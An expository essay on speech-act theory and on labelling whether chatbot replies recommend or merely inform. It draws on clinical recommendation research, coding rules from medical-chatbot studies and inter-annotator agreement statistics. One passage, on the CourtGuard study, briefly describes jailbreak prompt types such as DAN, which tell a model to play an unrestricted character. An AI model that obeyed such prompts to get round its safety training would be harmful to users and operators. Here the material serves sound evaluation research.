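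Tenchini, in *Doing More Than One Thing in Saying*, a survey of work on the question, reports that Johnson considers monism based on the speaker, on the audience and on a mixture of the two. Cousens, in *Tweet Acts and Quote-Tweetable Acts*, retells a version of the central example. Someone says "Please finish the reports by the end of the day" to Mel, who is their boss, and to Geri, who works for them. Using that example, the argument runs as follows:

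1. According to monism, each utterance has at most one force.
2. Whatever determines force must therefore never yield more than one. It could be something about the speaker, something about the audience, or both together.
3. The speaker's intention can't determine force alone, because an utterance can have a force that its speaker didn't intend, as Celia's do on Kukla's account.
4. The audience's uptake can't guarantee a single force, because hearers can differ. Mel takes the sentence as a request and Geri takes it as an order, and each responds appropriately.
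5. Combining the two doesn't guarantee a single force either. If the speaker means to request something of Mel and to order Geri, intention and uptake match in both cases. Where they don't match, the monist needs a rule for whose view prevails, and a rule adopted only to keep the number of forces at one would be ad hoc.
6. Monism is therefore hard to sustain.

A committed defender of the intention account will reject step 3 and say that Celia gave orders that nobody obeyed. But the speaker who addresses Mel and Geri still intends two different things, so the defender must still answer step 5. The argument shows that monism lacks a needed explanation, but it doesn't show that monism contradicts itself.

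### Several forces at once

Lewiński goes further and claims that speakers often perform several illocutionary acts on purpose with one utterance. If a speaker answers a friend's question about the time with "Chris has a watch", she makes an assertion. Through it, she also picks out Chris as the person to answer, apologises to her friend for not being able to tell the time herself, and asks Chris to tell it. Lewiński calls the relation between the assertion and these other acts vertical, as in Searle's account of indirect speech acts. The relation between the apology and the request is horizontal, because neither is a means to the other.

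In another of Lewiński's examples, a researcher asks both a fellow project leader and a postdoctoral researcher employed on the project, "Can you do it by tomorrow?" The question is a request to the colleague, who may decline with a good reason, and a politely worded instruction to the postdoc. Lewiński argues that both forces are real because the speaker intends each one, expects each hearer to recognise it and would stand by it. In a similar example from Searle in 1969, a wife who says "It's really quite late" at a party may be objecting to one guest's remark about how early it is while suggesting to her husband that they go home.

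Among other replies, monists can point to Searle's ranking of indirect acts, in which "Can you pass me the salt?" is a question on the surface but has one primary force, that of a request. This ranking explains the salt example, but it doesn't obviously explain an utterance that is an apology to one person and a request to another.

Monists can also say that Mel and Geri received the same act and that their positions explain why it obliges them differently. Cousens objects that Geri can be reprimanded for not finishing the reports and Mel can't, so the obligations differ in kind. The monists' reply still has some force, since requests and orders both belong to Searle's class of directives, and a policy that prohibits directives would treat them alike. It fails when the acts belong to different classes, as in Lewiński's example of a diner who announces that the restaurant has only chocolate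 mousse left. With this one utterance, the diner can recommend the mousse to a friend who loves it and refute another who had insisted that the restaurant never serves it so late.

Another reply is that the speaker does one thing to which several descriptions apply, just as a person who flips a switch at a meeting may thereby vote against a colleague. Lewiński concedes that it is simple and appealing to assume a single force per utterance, and that pluralism is justified only if it explains cases that monism can't. Lewiński doubts that researchers will get the evidence to determine how common those cases are.

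Johnson has since developed another alternative, illocutionary relativism, and presents it alongside Lewiński's view in *Some Varieties of Illocutionary Pluralism* (2023). Tenchini explains it with Lauren's remark to two friends, "I get so annoyed when the bus is delayed." Marcus responds as people do to a complaint. Niko, who borrowed Lauren's bicycle months ago, responds as though she had asked for it back. Lauren meant to explain why she had been quiet. For Johnson, the remark is a complaint relative to Marcus, a request relative to Niko and an explanation relative to Lauren, although only the explanation is fully successful. Lewiński would not count the request, because Lauren never intended it.

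Tenchini also reports an objection from Labinaz, who argues that Lewiński relies too heavily on the speaker and Johnson on the hearers. People negotiate which act an utterance performed, and they can challenge, confirm or retract it several turns later. Anyone who assigns a force to an utterance therefore has to look at the turns that follow it.

On Twitter (now X), a user can republish someone else's post with a comment. In Cousens's example, a politician posts "I will cut taxes!" and seven people republish it, describing it respectively as an assertion, a suggestion, an agreement, a promise, a threat, a concession and a warning. The politician replies to each in a way that accepts the description. Cousens argues that these later turns give the post all seven forces, one in each conversation.

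The argument uses David Lewis's idea of a conversational score, a running record of what participants may take for granted. Once someone says "I took my dog for a walk", the score includes the fact that they have a pet, unless somebody objects. Similarly, a comment that treats the post as a promise makes it appropriate in that conversation to expect the tax cut and to criticise the politician if it doesn't come. Cousens thinks the purpose of speech acts is to create such obligations, so the post has become a promise in that conversation. This has limits, since no comment could turn the post into a proposal of marriage. A monist can reply that the post has always been an assertion, which people later treated as other things. Cousens thinks the monist should still accept that participants are following the rules of their conversation.

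Some utterances may perform two acts at once, regardless of who is listening. Tenchini, who has defended this view of slurs with Frigerio, argues that a speaker who uses a slur in a statement or a question expresses contempt for a group as well as asserting or asking something. Michael Hancher made a similar point about invitations in 1979. A host who invites a guest is trying to get the guest to come, but is also making a commitment, so a guest whom the host then turns away has grounds to complain.

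### What each account implies for a label

The accounts give different explanations of a split among annotators, and so call for different labels.

| What settles the force | What a split among annotators can mean | Suitable label |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker's intention | Some annotators have misjudged the intention | One act, with a probability if the intention is unclear |
| Convention | Some annotators don't know the convention, or more than one convention fits | One act, or a list of those that fit |
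| The audience's uptake | The annotators belong to, or imagine, different audiences | One act for each specified audience |
| Several forces at once | Annotators may have noticed different acts | A separate yes or no for each act |

If the speaker's intention settles the force of an utterance, a label of 0.5 means that there is a correct answer but the evidence is evenly balanced. More information about the speaker could move the number towards 0 or 1, while more annotators reading the same few lines might not.

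If uptake determines which act an utterance performs, 0.5 is a share of the audience rather than the probability that the utterance is a particular act. Suppose half the residents of a town take the forum post "People like that should not be allowed in this town" as a call to drive people out. The post is then a call for half of that audience. Five annotators in another country could estimate that share only if they tended to read the post as the residents do, and the policy would still have to specify whose reading counts. If Cousens is right, the policy would also have to specify when the reading counts, since a label that was correct before a post spread could be wrong afterwards.

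When an utterance performs several acts, 0.5 is the wrong kind of label. Suppose a policy permits stating opinions but prohibits calling for people's exclusion. A forum post is then unsafe exactly when it calls for people's exclusion, whether or not it also states an opinion.

A monist who is sure that the post is one or the other, but can't tell which, assigns

P(*a* = 1) = 0.5, P(*d* = 1) = 0.5 and P(*a* = 1 and *d* = 1) = 0.

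The probability that the post is unsafe is then 0.5. A pluralist who thinks that the writer is stating an opinion to outsiders and urging neighbours to act assigns

*a* = 1 and *d* = 1.

These values add up to 2 rather than 1 because they aren't shares of a single answer. The post's unsafe label is 1, because the permitted act doesn't cancel the prohibited one. Averaging the permitted and prohibited acts into one score would give 0.5, which treats a clear violation as a doubtful one. If an operator blocks texts at a threshold of 0.6, a score of 0.5 lets the post through, while a score of 1 blocks it.

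A form that allows only one label can hide the fact that a post performs two acts. Suppose ten annotators must choose between "opinion" and "call for exclusion", and five choose each, so each label gets 0.5. The annotators may disagree, or they may all think the post is both and have picked whichever act struck them first. Asking a separate yes-or-no question about each act would distinguish these cases. If all ten answer yes to both questions, the split came from the form. If the five who chose "opinion" say the post is not a call for exclusion, the annotators do disagree.

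Lewiński distinguishes plurality, in which a speaker means an utterance to have several forces, from underdetermination, in which even the speaker hasn't settled its force and further conversation has to settle it. For an underdetermined utterance, marking every candidate act "yes" would be as misleading as picking one, so "unsettled" would be a more accurate label.

Deliberate ambiguity is harder to classify. In an example from Lewiński's career, a visiting professor who was informally looking for recruits told Lewiński, then finishing a doctorate, "I'm sure I'll see you soon in X, then!" It could have been a prediction, praise, a promise or a job offer, and Lewiński thinks the professor meant to keep all four open. Kent Bach and Robert Harnish, writing in 1979, would have said that deliberate ambiguity isn't an illocutionary act, because it depends on the audience not recognising the speaker's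 intention. A veiled threat that its author wants to be able to deny would be equally hard to classify.

Cousens suggests that different speech acts may depend on different conditions, with intention mattering most for some and uptake for others. For example, a bet requires the other party to accept it, while according to one analysis Cousens cites, a threat requires an intention to intimidate. If the conditions do differ, a policy that covers both threats and advice might need a different kind of label for each.

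### When the speaker is a language model

These accounts were developed for human speakers. A guardrail that checks an assistant's responses classifies text from a language model, and people dispute whether language models intend anything.

Suppose the model has no intentions. On the intention account, it then neither reports nor recommends anything when it replies "Many people find 400 mg of ibuprofen helps", so both annotators from the earlier example are wrong. A defender of the account might look for a person whose intention could count instead. The developer is a poor candidate because they neither wrote nor foresaw this reply. An operator might have intended the assistant to give only general information, but if that intention determined the act, the assistant could never recommend a drug by accident. A more workable option is to ask what a person would have meant by giving the same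 reply in the same conversation. Annotators can answer that question, although their label then describes the act of an imaginary speaker.

Lewiński's pluralism has the same difficulty, because it counts only forces that a speaker intends. The difficulty largely disappears when the assistant drafts a post that a user then publishes, because the user has intentions and publishing the words is the user's act.

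The convention account can still yield a force if the relevant convention doesn't require a particular state of mind. Naming a dose when someone asks about their own headaches is a recognisable way of recommending it, but also of giving information. Other acts need special standing, so a chatbot that pronounces a couple married fails for the same reason as Johnson's layperson. Promises are less clear, since a promise binds whoever makes it and it isn't obvious that anyone can hold a model to one.

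Language models pose the least difficulty for relativism. If a user responds to the reply as people normally respond to a recommendation, the reply is a recommendation relative to that user, whatever went on inside the model. Kukla's account also gives uptake a central role, but in the version Townsend describes, a speech act can also make the speaker answerable to the audience, which raises the question of who is answerable for what the assistant says.

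Townsend's discussion of groups suggests a possible answer, although it isn't about AI. A company can announce a product through a spokesperson without having a mind. It needs a recognised arrangement for speaking in its name, and an audience that treats the words as the company's. Townsend also cites Grace Paterson's view that the speaker is whoever the act makes responsible. A business that deploys an assistant to answer its customers has arguably arranged for the assistant to speak in its name, in which case it may have recommended the ibuprofen. The comparison is imperfect because a human spokesperson usually understands what the company wants to say.

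Cousens's account does not require the model to intend anything either, and it allows later turns to change which act an earlier reply performs. Suppose the user asks "So you're recommending 400 mg?" and the assistant answers "Yes". The first reply would now count as a recommendation in that conversation, even if it began as a report. A classifier that had checked only the first reply could not have detected this.

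## Telling a recommendation from information

Doctors also tell patients what tends to help, and researchers who study recorded consultations have had to decide which of these remarks are recommendations. Their recordings include what the patient said next, but an annotator who labels a single chatbot reply doesn't see the user's next message.

### Five ways to recommend a medicine

*Treatment Recommendations as Actions* (Stivers, Heritage and colleagues, 2017) analysed 697 recommendations of new medicines by primary care doctors in Southern California and England. The researchers included any remark that could be understood as recommending a new medicine, even if it only recommended "something". They left out dosage changes and questions about whether the patient had already tried a medicine.

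They describe the remarks in terms of epistemic authority, which belongs to the person who knows something, such as what is causing a rash, and deontic authority, which belongs to the person who decides what someone will do about it. Doctors rarely wait for a patient to agree with a diagnosis, but they do wait for the patient to agree to a treatment. If the patient doesn't, the doctor usually repeats, justifies or changes the recommendation.

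Earlier research had placed doctors' directives on a scale from orders to mild suggestions, according to the review *Communication in Primary Healthcare*. With two kinds of authority, Stivers and colleagues could also distinguish between remarks that are equally mild. They found five actions:

- A pronouncement presents the decision as already made, as in "I'm going to start you on Bactrim" (an antibiotic). The doctor claims both to know what is needed and to decide on it.
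- A suggestion, such as "You could try Claritin for that", keeps the claim to knowledge but leaves the decision to the patient.
- A proposal, such as "Why don't we put you on the plain Allegra", invites the patient to share the decision. Doctors tend to make proposals when they are unsure about the diagnosis or whether the treatment will work.
- An offer, such as "Would you like me to give you a stronger pain killer", treats the medicine as something the patient may want. The doctor takes no position on whether it is necessary.
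- An assertion, such as "Sometimes what helps is using a little bit of cortisone cream", says that a treatment works without telling anyone to use it.

| Action | Who knows | Who decides | UK share | US share | How often patients resisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pronouncement | The doctor | The doctor | 29% | 65% | 11% |
| Suggestion | The doctor | The patient | 24% | 21% | 13% |
| Proposal | The doctor, with doubts | Both | 16% | 4% | 30% |
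| Offer | The doctor takes no position on need | The patient | 15% | 5% | 30% |
| Assertion | The doctor | Left open | 16% | 5% | About as often as pronouncements |

Stivers and colleagues give counts by country for every action except pronouncements. Those counts match the shares in the table if the sample had 393 British and 304 American recommendations, but their description of the data reverses the two totals.

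American doctors used pronouncements more than twice as often as British doctors, even after Stivers and colleagues allowed for the type of medicine and whether the illness was acute or chronic. American patients may be more willing to accept prescriptions, or British medical training may put more weight on shared decisions. Annotators from the two countries could therefore expect recommendations to sound different, although the researchers didn't test this.

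Patients were about equally likely to respond to each of the five actions, but they resisted proposals and offers much more often than pronouncements and suggestions. Firm wording may discourage resistance, or doctors may choose it when they don't expect resistance.

A recommendation can also look like information because it is phrased as a statement. "I'm going to start you on Bactrim" is grammatically a statement about the doctor's own plans, but it leaves the patient less choice than any of the other examples. One British doctor told a patient who was reluctant to keep taking painkillers, "I would take them", which is literally about what the doctor would do. An offer also commits the doctor to prescribing something if the patient says yes, so it partly resembles Searle's commissives. Stivers and colleagues count offers as directives because they define directives broadly.

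### Assertions

The ibuprofen reply, "Many people find 400 mg of ibuprofen helps", closely resembles the remarks that Stivers and colleagues call assertions. They place these at the boundary between informing and recommending, and they argue that a doctor's epistemic authority can give an assertion deontic force through a series of inferences. The inferences might go like this:

1. The doctor says that a treatment helps with a condition.
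2. The patient has that condition and has come to the doctor to do something about it.
3. The doctor knows which treatments work, and would probably mention this one only if it were relevant to the patient.
4. The doctor therefore probably thinks the patient should take it.

A patient who stops at the first step has learned a fact, but must reach the fourth to hear a recommendation. Some assertions leave more of these steps to the patient than others. "There is medicine" leaves nearly all of them. "Muscle relaxants are a very good choice in this type of pain" connects the treatment to the patient's condition. One doctor went further, saying there were antidepressants that would work well "for you". The ibuprofen reply doesn't mention the user's headaches, but it answers a question about them.

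Doctors in the study tended to use assertions when a patient had resisted treatment or wanted a different one. In one American consultation, a patient with mild symptoms had waited two months to come in, and came only because her sister was worried. After explaining the infection, the doctor said "There is medication", without naming a drug or saying she needed it. When she didn't respond at once, he added "and we have it here". Another patient asked for amoxicillin, an antibiotic, and the doctor refused because she had a cold. He then mentioned Actifed, a medication that would "take care of that", and she nodded and said "Okay".

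Stivers and colleagues counted assertions as recommendations because patients responded to them as such 78% of the time. The coding therefore depended on how the audience took the assertion, as force does on some philosophical accounts. But this is weaker evidence than it first appears, because the 78% seems to include patients who merely acknowledged what the doctor had said, and people also say "okay" to facts. The rate was also lower than the 87% for the other four actions, and patients explicitly accepted only 16% of assertions, compared with 33% of the other recommendations.

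The sample is also biased towards the conclusion. The researchers included only remarks they could understand as recommendations, so they left out any statement about a treatment that they took as pure information. The 78% therefore can't show how often patients take general statements about medicines as recommendations.

The rule also counts assertions that received no response as recommendations. They would not be recommendations if the hearer's uptake determined the force of each remark. Stivers and colleagues instead classify every remark of a given type by the usual response to that type, which is closer to identifying a convention.

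### What a nod shows

Toerien (2017), in *Deferring the Decision Point*, applied the same five categories to 224 consultations at two British neuroscience centres and came to a different conclusion about assertions. Of the 50 recommendations that met the criteria, 24 (48%) were assertions, three times the share in British primary care. Patients almost always answered them with a nod, an "mm" or silence, and none accepted the treatment straight away. Toerien concludes that they usually took the assertion as information.

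In one case, a woman with multiple sclerosis described how exhausted she was by a job that her employer couldn't change. The neurologist said there were medications that could help with her sensory symptoms and her fatigue. She said "Mhm" and "Yeah", and he then asked how much caffeine she drank. After finishing his questions, he suggested "putting you on a drug called gabapentin", and she said "Okay". When he first mentioned medications, he told her that her problem might have a solution but didn't require her to decide anything.

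Toerien found this use of assertions in six cases, and in all six the neurologist later made an explicit recommendation. In another 14, the neurologist used assertions to set out several treatments or to explain that the patient could choose whether to have any treatment. In the remaining four, the neurologist cautiously named a single drug. Assertions worked well for these purposes because a patient could acknowledge them without appearing to accept or refuse a treatment.

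This is good evidence that an assertion can leave a decision for later, but not that assertions are neutral. Toerien points out that all 24 favoured treatment to some degree, because each presented a treatment as a way of dealing with the patient's complaint. Lists of options may not be neutral either. *The Role of Health Care Communication in Treatment Outcomes*, a 2022 review, notes that doctors can restrict a patient's choice while appearing to offer one, by ruling options out or indicating which they prefer.

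One neurology patient clearly heard a recommendation. The neurologist said that the usual treatment for his tremor was a tablet called a beta blocker, and the patient objected that he was already taking simvastatin, which he apparently thought was the same kind of drug. A general fact about tremors gave him no reason to object, so he must have taken the remark to be about what he should do. The neurologist corrected him and kept seeking his agreement, which confirmed the patient's interpretation.

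*How Psychiatrists Recommend Treatment and Its Relationship with Patient Uptake* (Thompson and McCabe, 2018) covers British outpatient consultations with people who had psychosis. Thompson and McCabe excluded assertions because they wanted to examine only explicit attempts to get the patient to do something. According to Toerien, assertions had made up 15% of the recommendations in the psychiatric data. Of the remaining 96 recommendations, 31% were proposals, 30% suggestions, 25% pronouncements and 14% offers.

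The pattern of resistance resembled the one in primary care. Patients actively resisted 43% of proposals and 62% of offers, but only 8% of pronouncements and 3% of suggestions. The 62% is imprecise because there were just 13 offers. In one case, a psychiatrist wondered aloud whether it would be worth slightly increasing a patient's injection, and the patient immediately said no. She had repeatedly denied having symptoms before he made this tentative proposal, so he may well have expected her answer.

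Thompson and McCabe also found that psychiatrists mostly used "I" to endorse their suggestions, "we" in proposals, and "you" in offers that referred to the patient's wishes. The ibuprofen reply has none of these cues, since it refers only to "many people".

In 41% of cases, the patient only acknowledged the recommendation, which Thompson and McCabe treat as possible passive resistance. For example, a psychiatrist suggested prescribing procyclidine to reduce a patient's shaking. The patient stayed silent while the psychiatrist explained the benefits, and eventually said "Right". The psychiatrist then asked whether that would be okay, so he evidently didn't take "Right" as agreement.

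"Right" can therefore be a reply to a recommendation, an acknowledgement of information or a polite way of not agreeing. These interpretations don't conflict, because its meaning depends on what the doctor has just done. So a coder who is unsure whether the doctor made a recommendation can't tell from "Right" alone.

The user's response can show how they understood the ibuprofen reply. A user who answers "I can't, I have a stomach ulcer" has taken it as a recommendation, whereas "ok" fits both annotators' readings. The speaker's next words can also help. *An absence of equipoise*, a study of consultations about breast cancer surgery, describes a surgeon telling a patient that she would be "an excellent candidate" for breast-conserving surgery if a further biopsy was negative. That could have been information about her options, but the surgeon then made it a recommendation by adding, "That's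 what you need to have done."

### Coding rules for chatbot replies

Researchers who study medical chatbots often have thousands of replies to classify and little or no record of how users interpreted them, so they usually write a rule for what counts as a recommendation.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, gave randomly selected patients at a Chinese hospital access to a chatbot before their appointments. They used the language model GPT-4o to analyse the 1,192 resulting exchanges. For each type of treatment or test that a reply mentioned, GPT-4o judged separately whether the reply recommended it and whether the reply cautioned against it. A reply could do both, as when it recommended a drug for fever and warned about side effects.

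Under their rules, instructions about dosage, timing or use count as a recommendation even if the reply never tells the patient to take anything. One of their examples, which says that antihistamines "such as loratadine at a dose of 10 mg once daily" can be used to relieve itching, counts as a recommendation without a caution. Telling patients to ask a doctor whether to use a drug does not count as recommending it, but telling them to use it under a doctor's guidance does.

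Chen and colleagues justify the dosage rule by arguing that dosage instructions mean the same in practice as an explicit recommendation. A patient who knows the drug and the dose can act on the instructions. However, the rule then depends partly on what a reply enables someone to do. Applied literally, it would also cover "Never take more than 1,200 mg of ibuprofen a day", although the separate question about cautions would at least record the warning.

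Rules like these can affect a study's main findings. Chen and colleagues report that when the chatbot discussed diagnostic tests, it recommended them without caution 94.5% of the time, whereas it attached cautions to 69.7% of its mentions of ordinary medicines. But they also counted a list of tests and their purposes as a recommendation to have those tests, so a stricter rule might have lowered the 94.5% figure.

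The experiment's results don't depend on the coding. Access to the chatbot reduced the chance of a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%, and raised the chance of a diagnostic test by 2.7 points, from 23%, even though the interface displayed a prominent reminder that the chatbot was no substitute for professional advice. The replies evidently influenced some patients, but plain information can do that too, so we can't tell from the experiment which replies were recommendations.

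Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026), in *Curbside Chatbots*, tried to separate recommendations from information. They gave 19 mental health cases to 41 language models and classified how each of the 35,055 replies treated every intervention it named. "Recommended" meant the reply suggested the intervention, endorsed it or presented it as a good option for this person. "Neutral" meant the reply named it without endorsement, for example in a definition. The other two labels were "advised against" and "mixed". A language model assigned the labels, and pairs of researchers from the team independently labelled a sample to check them.

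In the first round, almost all of the human coders' disagreements were about whether an intervention was recommended or neutral. Flathers and colleagues then added a rule for treatments that a reply described but did not recommend as a first choice. Coders were to choose "recommended" if the reply presented the treatment as a real option for later, and "neutral" if it only described the treatment. Agreement on the four labels, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose only from 0.57 in the first round to 0.61 on a new set of replies. On this scale, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement on whether a reply advised against an intervention was much higher, at 0.84.

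The main results use only that simpler distinction, so neutral and mixed mentions count as recommendations. Flathers and colleagues argue that someone who asks for options may take any option in the answer as a recommendation. Their reasoning resembles that of Stivers and colleagues, but it relies on how users might respond rather than on a record of how they did.

The change had little effect on the totals. It raised the share of recommended interventions from 85.3% to 91.2%, since neutral mentions of treatments were rare. In the final human check, both coders chose "recommended" for 2,171 interventions and "neutral" for only 28. This may be because most replies to a request for a recommendation contain recommendations. Coders may also be unable to agree on what counts as a neutral mention, and the first-round results suggest that this is at least part of the explanation.

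A third approach makes the verdict depend on whether the reply includes a disclaimer. *NodeSyn* (Rashid, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a Google study of how to generate test questions for chatbots, used a language model to sort replies to medical questions into three groups. Some replies disclosed that the chatbot was not a medical professional, or could not give medical advice, and then gave specific instructions. Some made that disclosure but gave only general information. The rest answered without a disclosure.

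Only replies without a disclaimer counted as failures. As under AILuminate's disclaimer rule, a reply with a disclaimer could pass even if it gave exact doses, for example of loperamide for severe diarrhoea. A reply that explained the difference between anxiety and a heart attack without a disclaimer would fail, even if it recommended nothing. Four chatbots failed about 30% of the time on average on the questions that Rashid and colleagues designed to be most demanding. That figure measures missing disclaimers, so it is weak evidence of how often the chatbots recommended treatments.

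### The ibuprofen reply under each rule

The table applies these rules to the original reply and two small variations, assuming that the rule of Stivers and colleagues holds for chatbots as well as doctors.

| Rule | "Many people find 400 mg of ibuprofen helps" | The same reply without the dose | The original reply plus "I'm an AI, not a doctor" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stivers and colleagues | Recommendation, as an assertion | Recommendation, as an assertion | Recommendation, as an assertion |
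| Chen and colleagues | Recommendation, because it gives a dose | Depends on whether "helps" endorses the drug | Recommendation, because it gives a dose |
| Flathers and colleagues, four labels | Recommended or neutral | Recommended or neutral | Recommended or neutral |
| Flathers and colleagues, main measure | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended |
| Rashid and colleagues | Failure | Failure | Pass, probably as disclosure with instructions |

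The four-label version is the only one under which the two original annotators still choose different labels, "recommended" and "neutral". The other rules settle how to label the original reply, but they don't resolve that disagreement.

Removing "400 mg" affects how a reply is classified under Chen and colleagues' rule but not under Rashid and colleagues' definition of failure. Adding a disclaimer affects the classification only under Rashid and colleagues' definition. A developer could therefore improve a chatbot's score under that definition by adding a one-sentence disclaimer to every reply, even if users still took the replies the same way.

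Disclaimers may have some effect on how users interpret a reply. Users infer "you should take it" from "this helps" partly because of the speaker's expertise, so a chatbot that says it isn't a doctor gives them less reason to make that inference. But they may still assume that the chatbot knows a good deal about medicines. Researchers could test whether a disclaimer changes the speech act by asking users what they thought the chatbot was telling them to do.

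A dosage rule could also make chatbots appear to treat audiences differently. Flathers and colleagues studied how models discussed lisdexamfetamine, a drug for binge-eating disorder. Replies to clinicians included a dose in 70 of 240 mentions, while replies to patients and caregivers did so in 4 of 265 and usually referred to a prescriber instead. The dosage rule alone would pick out far more replies to clinicians, although many replies to patients also presented the drug as a good option.

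Rules about visible features, such as a dose or a disclaimer, are easy to apply, and other researchers can repeat the measurement. But high agreement under such a rule shows that annotators can find the feature, not that they agree on whether the reply was a recommendation.

### Policies that depend on the distinction

Some developers instruct their models to inform users without advising them. Chen and colleagues report that OpenAI, in the April 2025 version of its guidelines for model behaviour, told models to provide medical information but not definitive advice, and to include disclaimers referring users to licensed professionals. For mental health, OpenAI was stricter and told models not to recommend specific treatments or medications.

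The ibuprofen reply might satisfy the general instruction on either annotator's reading, because even a recommendation worded as "many people find" is hardly definitive. Under the mental health instruction, the same disagreement would change the verdict, because "Many people with depression find sertraline helps" complies as information but not as a recommendation.

An auditor would have trouble using Flathers and colleagues' measures to check compliance with that instruction. Their main measure counts neutral mentions as recommendations, so a model that only described treatments would appear to recommend them. The four labels distinguish neutral mentions from recommendations, but human coders agreed on those labels much less well.

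Chen and colleagues argue that liability partly explains where developers draw these lines. One stated aim of OpenAI's guidelines was to protect the company from legal and reputational harm, and a developer faces more legal risk from recommending a drug than from recommending a test. "Get a blood test" and "Take ibuprofen" are both directives, so a policy that restricts only the second distinguishes between them by risk.

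California's Assembly Bill 489, signed in October 2025, focuses instead on the authority that an AI system appears to have, regardless of whether it informs or recommends. Chen and colleagues explain that the law prohibits AI developers and deployers from using terms, phrases or design elements that imply that a licensed health professional is providing the care. State licensing boards can investigate and penalise violations. A chatbot called "Dr Ava, your online physician" could break the law while giving only general facts about ibuprofen, but a clearly labelled AI assistant that said "Take 400 mg" would not break this prohibition merely by making a recommendation.

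## Agreement coefficients and the best score a classifier can reach

The coders who sorted chatbots' treatment advice into four labels reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.61. An invented dataset of 1,000 chatbot replies can show how to interpret such a figure and what it implies for a classifier trained on the labels. All annotators would agree on how to label 800 of the replies. The other 200 are like the ibuprofen reply, with 60% of annotators calling each one unsafe and 40% calling it safe.

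### Percent agreement, kappa and alpha

Percent agreement is the share of items to which two annotators give the same label. Two annotators chosen at random always agree on the 800 clear replies. On each of the 200 contested replies, both say "unsafe" with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and both say "safe" with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so they agree 52% of the time. The expected total is 800 + 104 = 904 agreements out of 1,000, or 90.4%.

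Percent agreement can be high simply because one label is common. Two annotators who each marked a random 95% of replies safe, without reading any, would agree on about 90.5% of them. Researchers therefore usually correct for chance. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to these measures, gives the formula for Cohen's kappa:

κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

Here *P*ₒ is the observed agreement, and *P*ₑ is the agreement expected if each annotator used the labels at their usual rates but ignored the text. As with alpha, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

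Cohen's kappa is for two annotators who both label every item. Fleiss' kappa allows more annotators, and different people can label different items as long as each item gets the same number of labels. It calculates *P*ₑ from everyone's labels pooled together. Krippendorff's alpha also allows for missing labels and for numerical scales. It compares the observed disagreement *D*ₒ with the disagreement *D*ₑ expected by chance:

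α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

When two annotators label everything, alpha is only approximately equivalent to Cohen's kappa, because alpha pools the two annotators' labels and Cohen's kappa does not. James describes the two as equivalent in this case.

The intraclass correlation is mainly for numerical ratings, such as severity on a scale from 0 to 10. It is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between items, rather than from differences between annotators or random error. Different versions measure the reliability of a single rating or of the average of several ratings. If "safe" is coded as 0 and "unsafe" as 1, the simplest single-rating version is almost identical to Fleiss' kappa in a large dataset.

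Suppose that 400 of the 800 clear replies are unsafe. An annotator also labels 120 of the 200 contested replies unsafe on average, so 52% of all labels are unsafe. Chance agreement is 0.52² + 0.48² ≈ 0.501, and kappa is (0.904 − 0.501) / (1 − 0.501) ≈ 0.81. If only 50 of the clear replies are unsafe, the share of unsafe labels is 17% and chance agreement rises to 0.718. Kappa then falls to 0.66, even though the annotators still disagree about the same 200 replies in the same proportions.

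Other coefficients behave differently when one label is rare. With two possible labels, Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein's *S* always sets chance agreement at 50%. Gwet's AC1, which was designed for unbalanced labels, sets it at 2π(1 − π), where π is the overall rate of unsafe labels.

| Measure | 400 clear replies unsafe | 50 clear replies unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 90.4% | 90.4% |
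| Fleiss' kappa, alpha or intraclass correlation | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| *S* | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| AC1 | 0.81 | 0.87 |

Simulations in *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) produced the same pattern. When annotators made random mistakes and one label was very rare, the measure that pools all annotators' labels fell, AC1 rose, and the equivalent of *S* stayed constant.

Kappa's fall isn't necessarily a defect. 120 of every 170 unsafe labels are on contested replies when 50 of the clear replies are unsafe, compared with 120 of every 520 when 400 are. An operator who wants to know how far to trust an "unsafe" label therefore has good reason to prefer kappa.

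### The effect of prevalence in real labels

*Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) credits Feinstein and Cicchetti with describing how high agreement can accompany a low kappa. For example, in the guardrail study *CourtGuard*, Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues (2026) had three people label chatbot replies to nine kinds of prompt, most of them attempts to get around a model's safety training. On replies to DAN prompts, which tell the model to play a character without restrictions, the annotators were unanimous 92% of the time, but kappa was 0.53. On replies to AutoDAN prompts, which an algorithm writes, they were unanimous 83% of the time and kappa was 0.77. If every reply had three labels, these figures imply that the rarer label made up about 6% of the labels in the DAN set and 48% in the AutoDAN set.

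Replies to another kind of prompt, called Puzzler, had a kappa of 0.48, close to the figure for DAN, but the annotators were unanimous on only 64% of them. Someone who saw only the two kappas would think the labels were about equally consistent.

Kappa is undefined when every label is the same, because the formula then divides zero by zero. Suleymanov and colleagues report a kappa of 1 for two sets on which the annotators always agreed. The classifiers' scores imply that one of these sets contained only safe replies and the other only unsafe ones. Without these two sets, the average kappa falls from 0.79 to 0.72.

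### Customary thresholds

Researchers often interpret kappa using Landis and Koch's 1977 scale, which counts values above about 0.4 as moderate agreement, above 0.6 as substantial and above 0.8 as almost perfect. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026), a critique of how researchers evaluate AI agents, objects that the scale comes from behavioural science and has no special authority for AI. Caban recommends an alpha of at least 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for scoring safety or bias, and 0.80 for deployment decisions. The 0.67 threshold comes from Krippendorff, and the other two are Caban's own proposals.

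Prevalence also affects whether a dataset meets these thresholds. The invented dataset passes the strictest of Caban's three tests with 400 clear unsafe replies, but fails the most lenient with 50. *Multi-Label Agreement* also advises against universal labels such as "good" and "poor", partly because a coefficient's lowest possible value depends on the number of annotators and how common each label is.

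### The ceiling on matching an annotator

None of these coefficients directly gives the best score that a classifier could reach. To find it, let *p* be the share of annotators who would call an item unsafe. A classifier that answers "unsafe" matches a randomly chosen annotator with probability *p*, and one that answers "safe" does so with probability 1 − *p*. The most it can achieve on that item is therefore max(*p*, 1 − *p*). The ceiling is the average of this over all items, which for the 1,000 replies is

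(800 × 1 + 200 × 0.6) / 1,000 = 92%.

A classifier that perfectly imitated a human annotator, calling a random 60% of the contested replies unsafe, would score 90.4%. It would score higher if it always chose the majority label.

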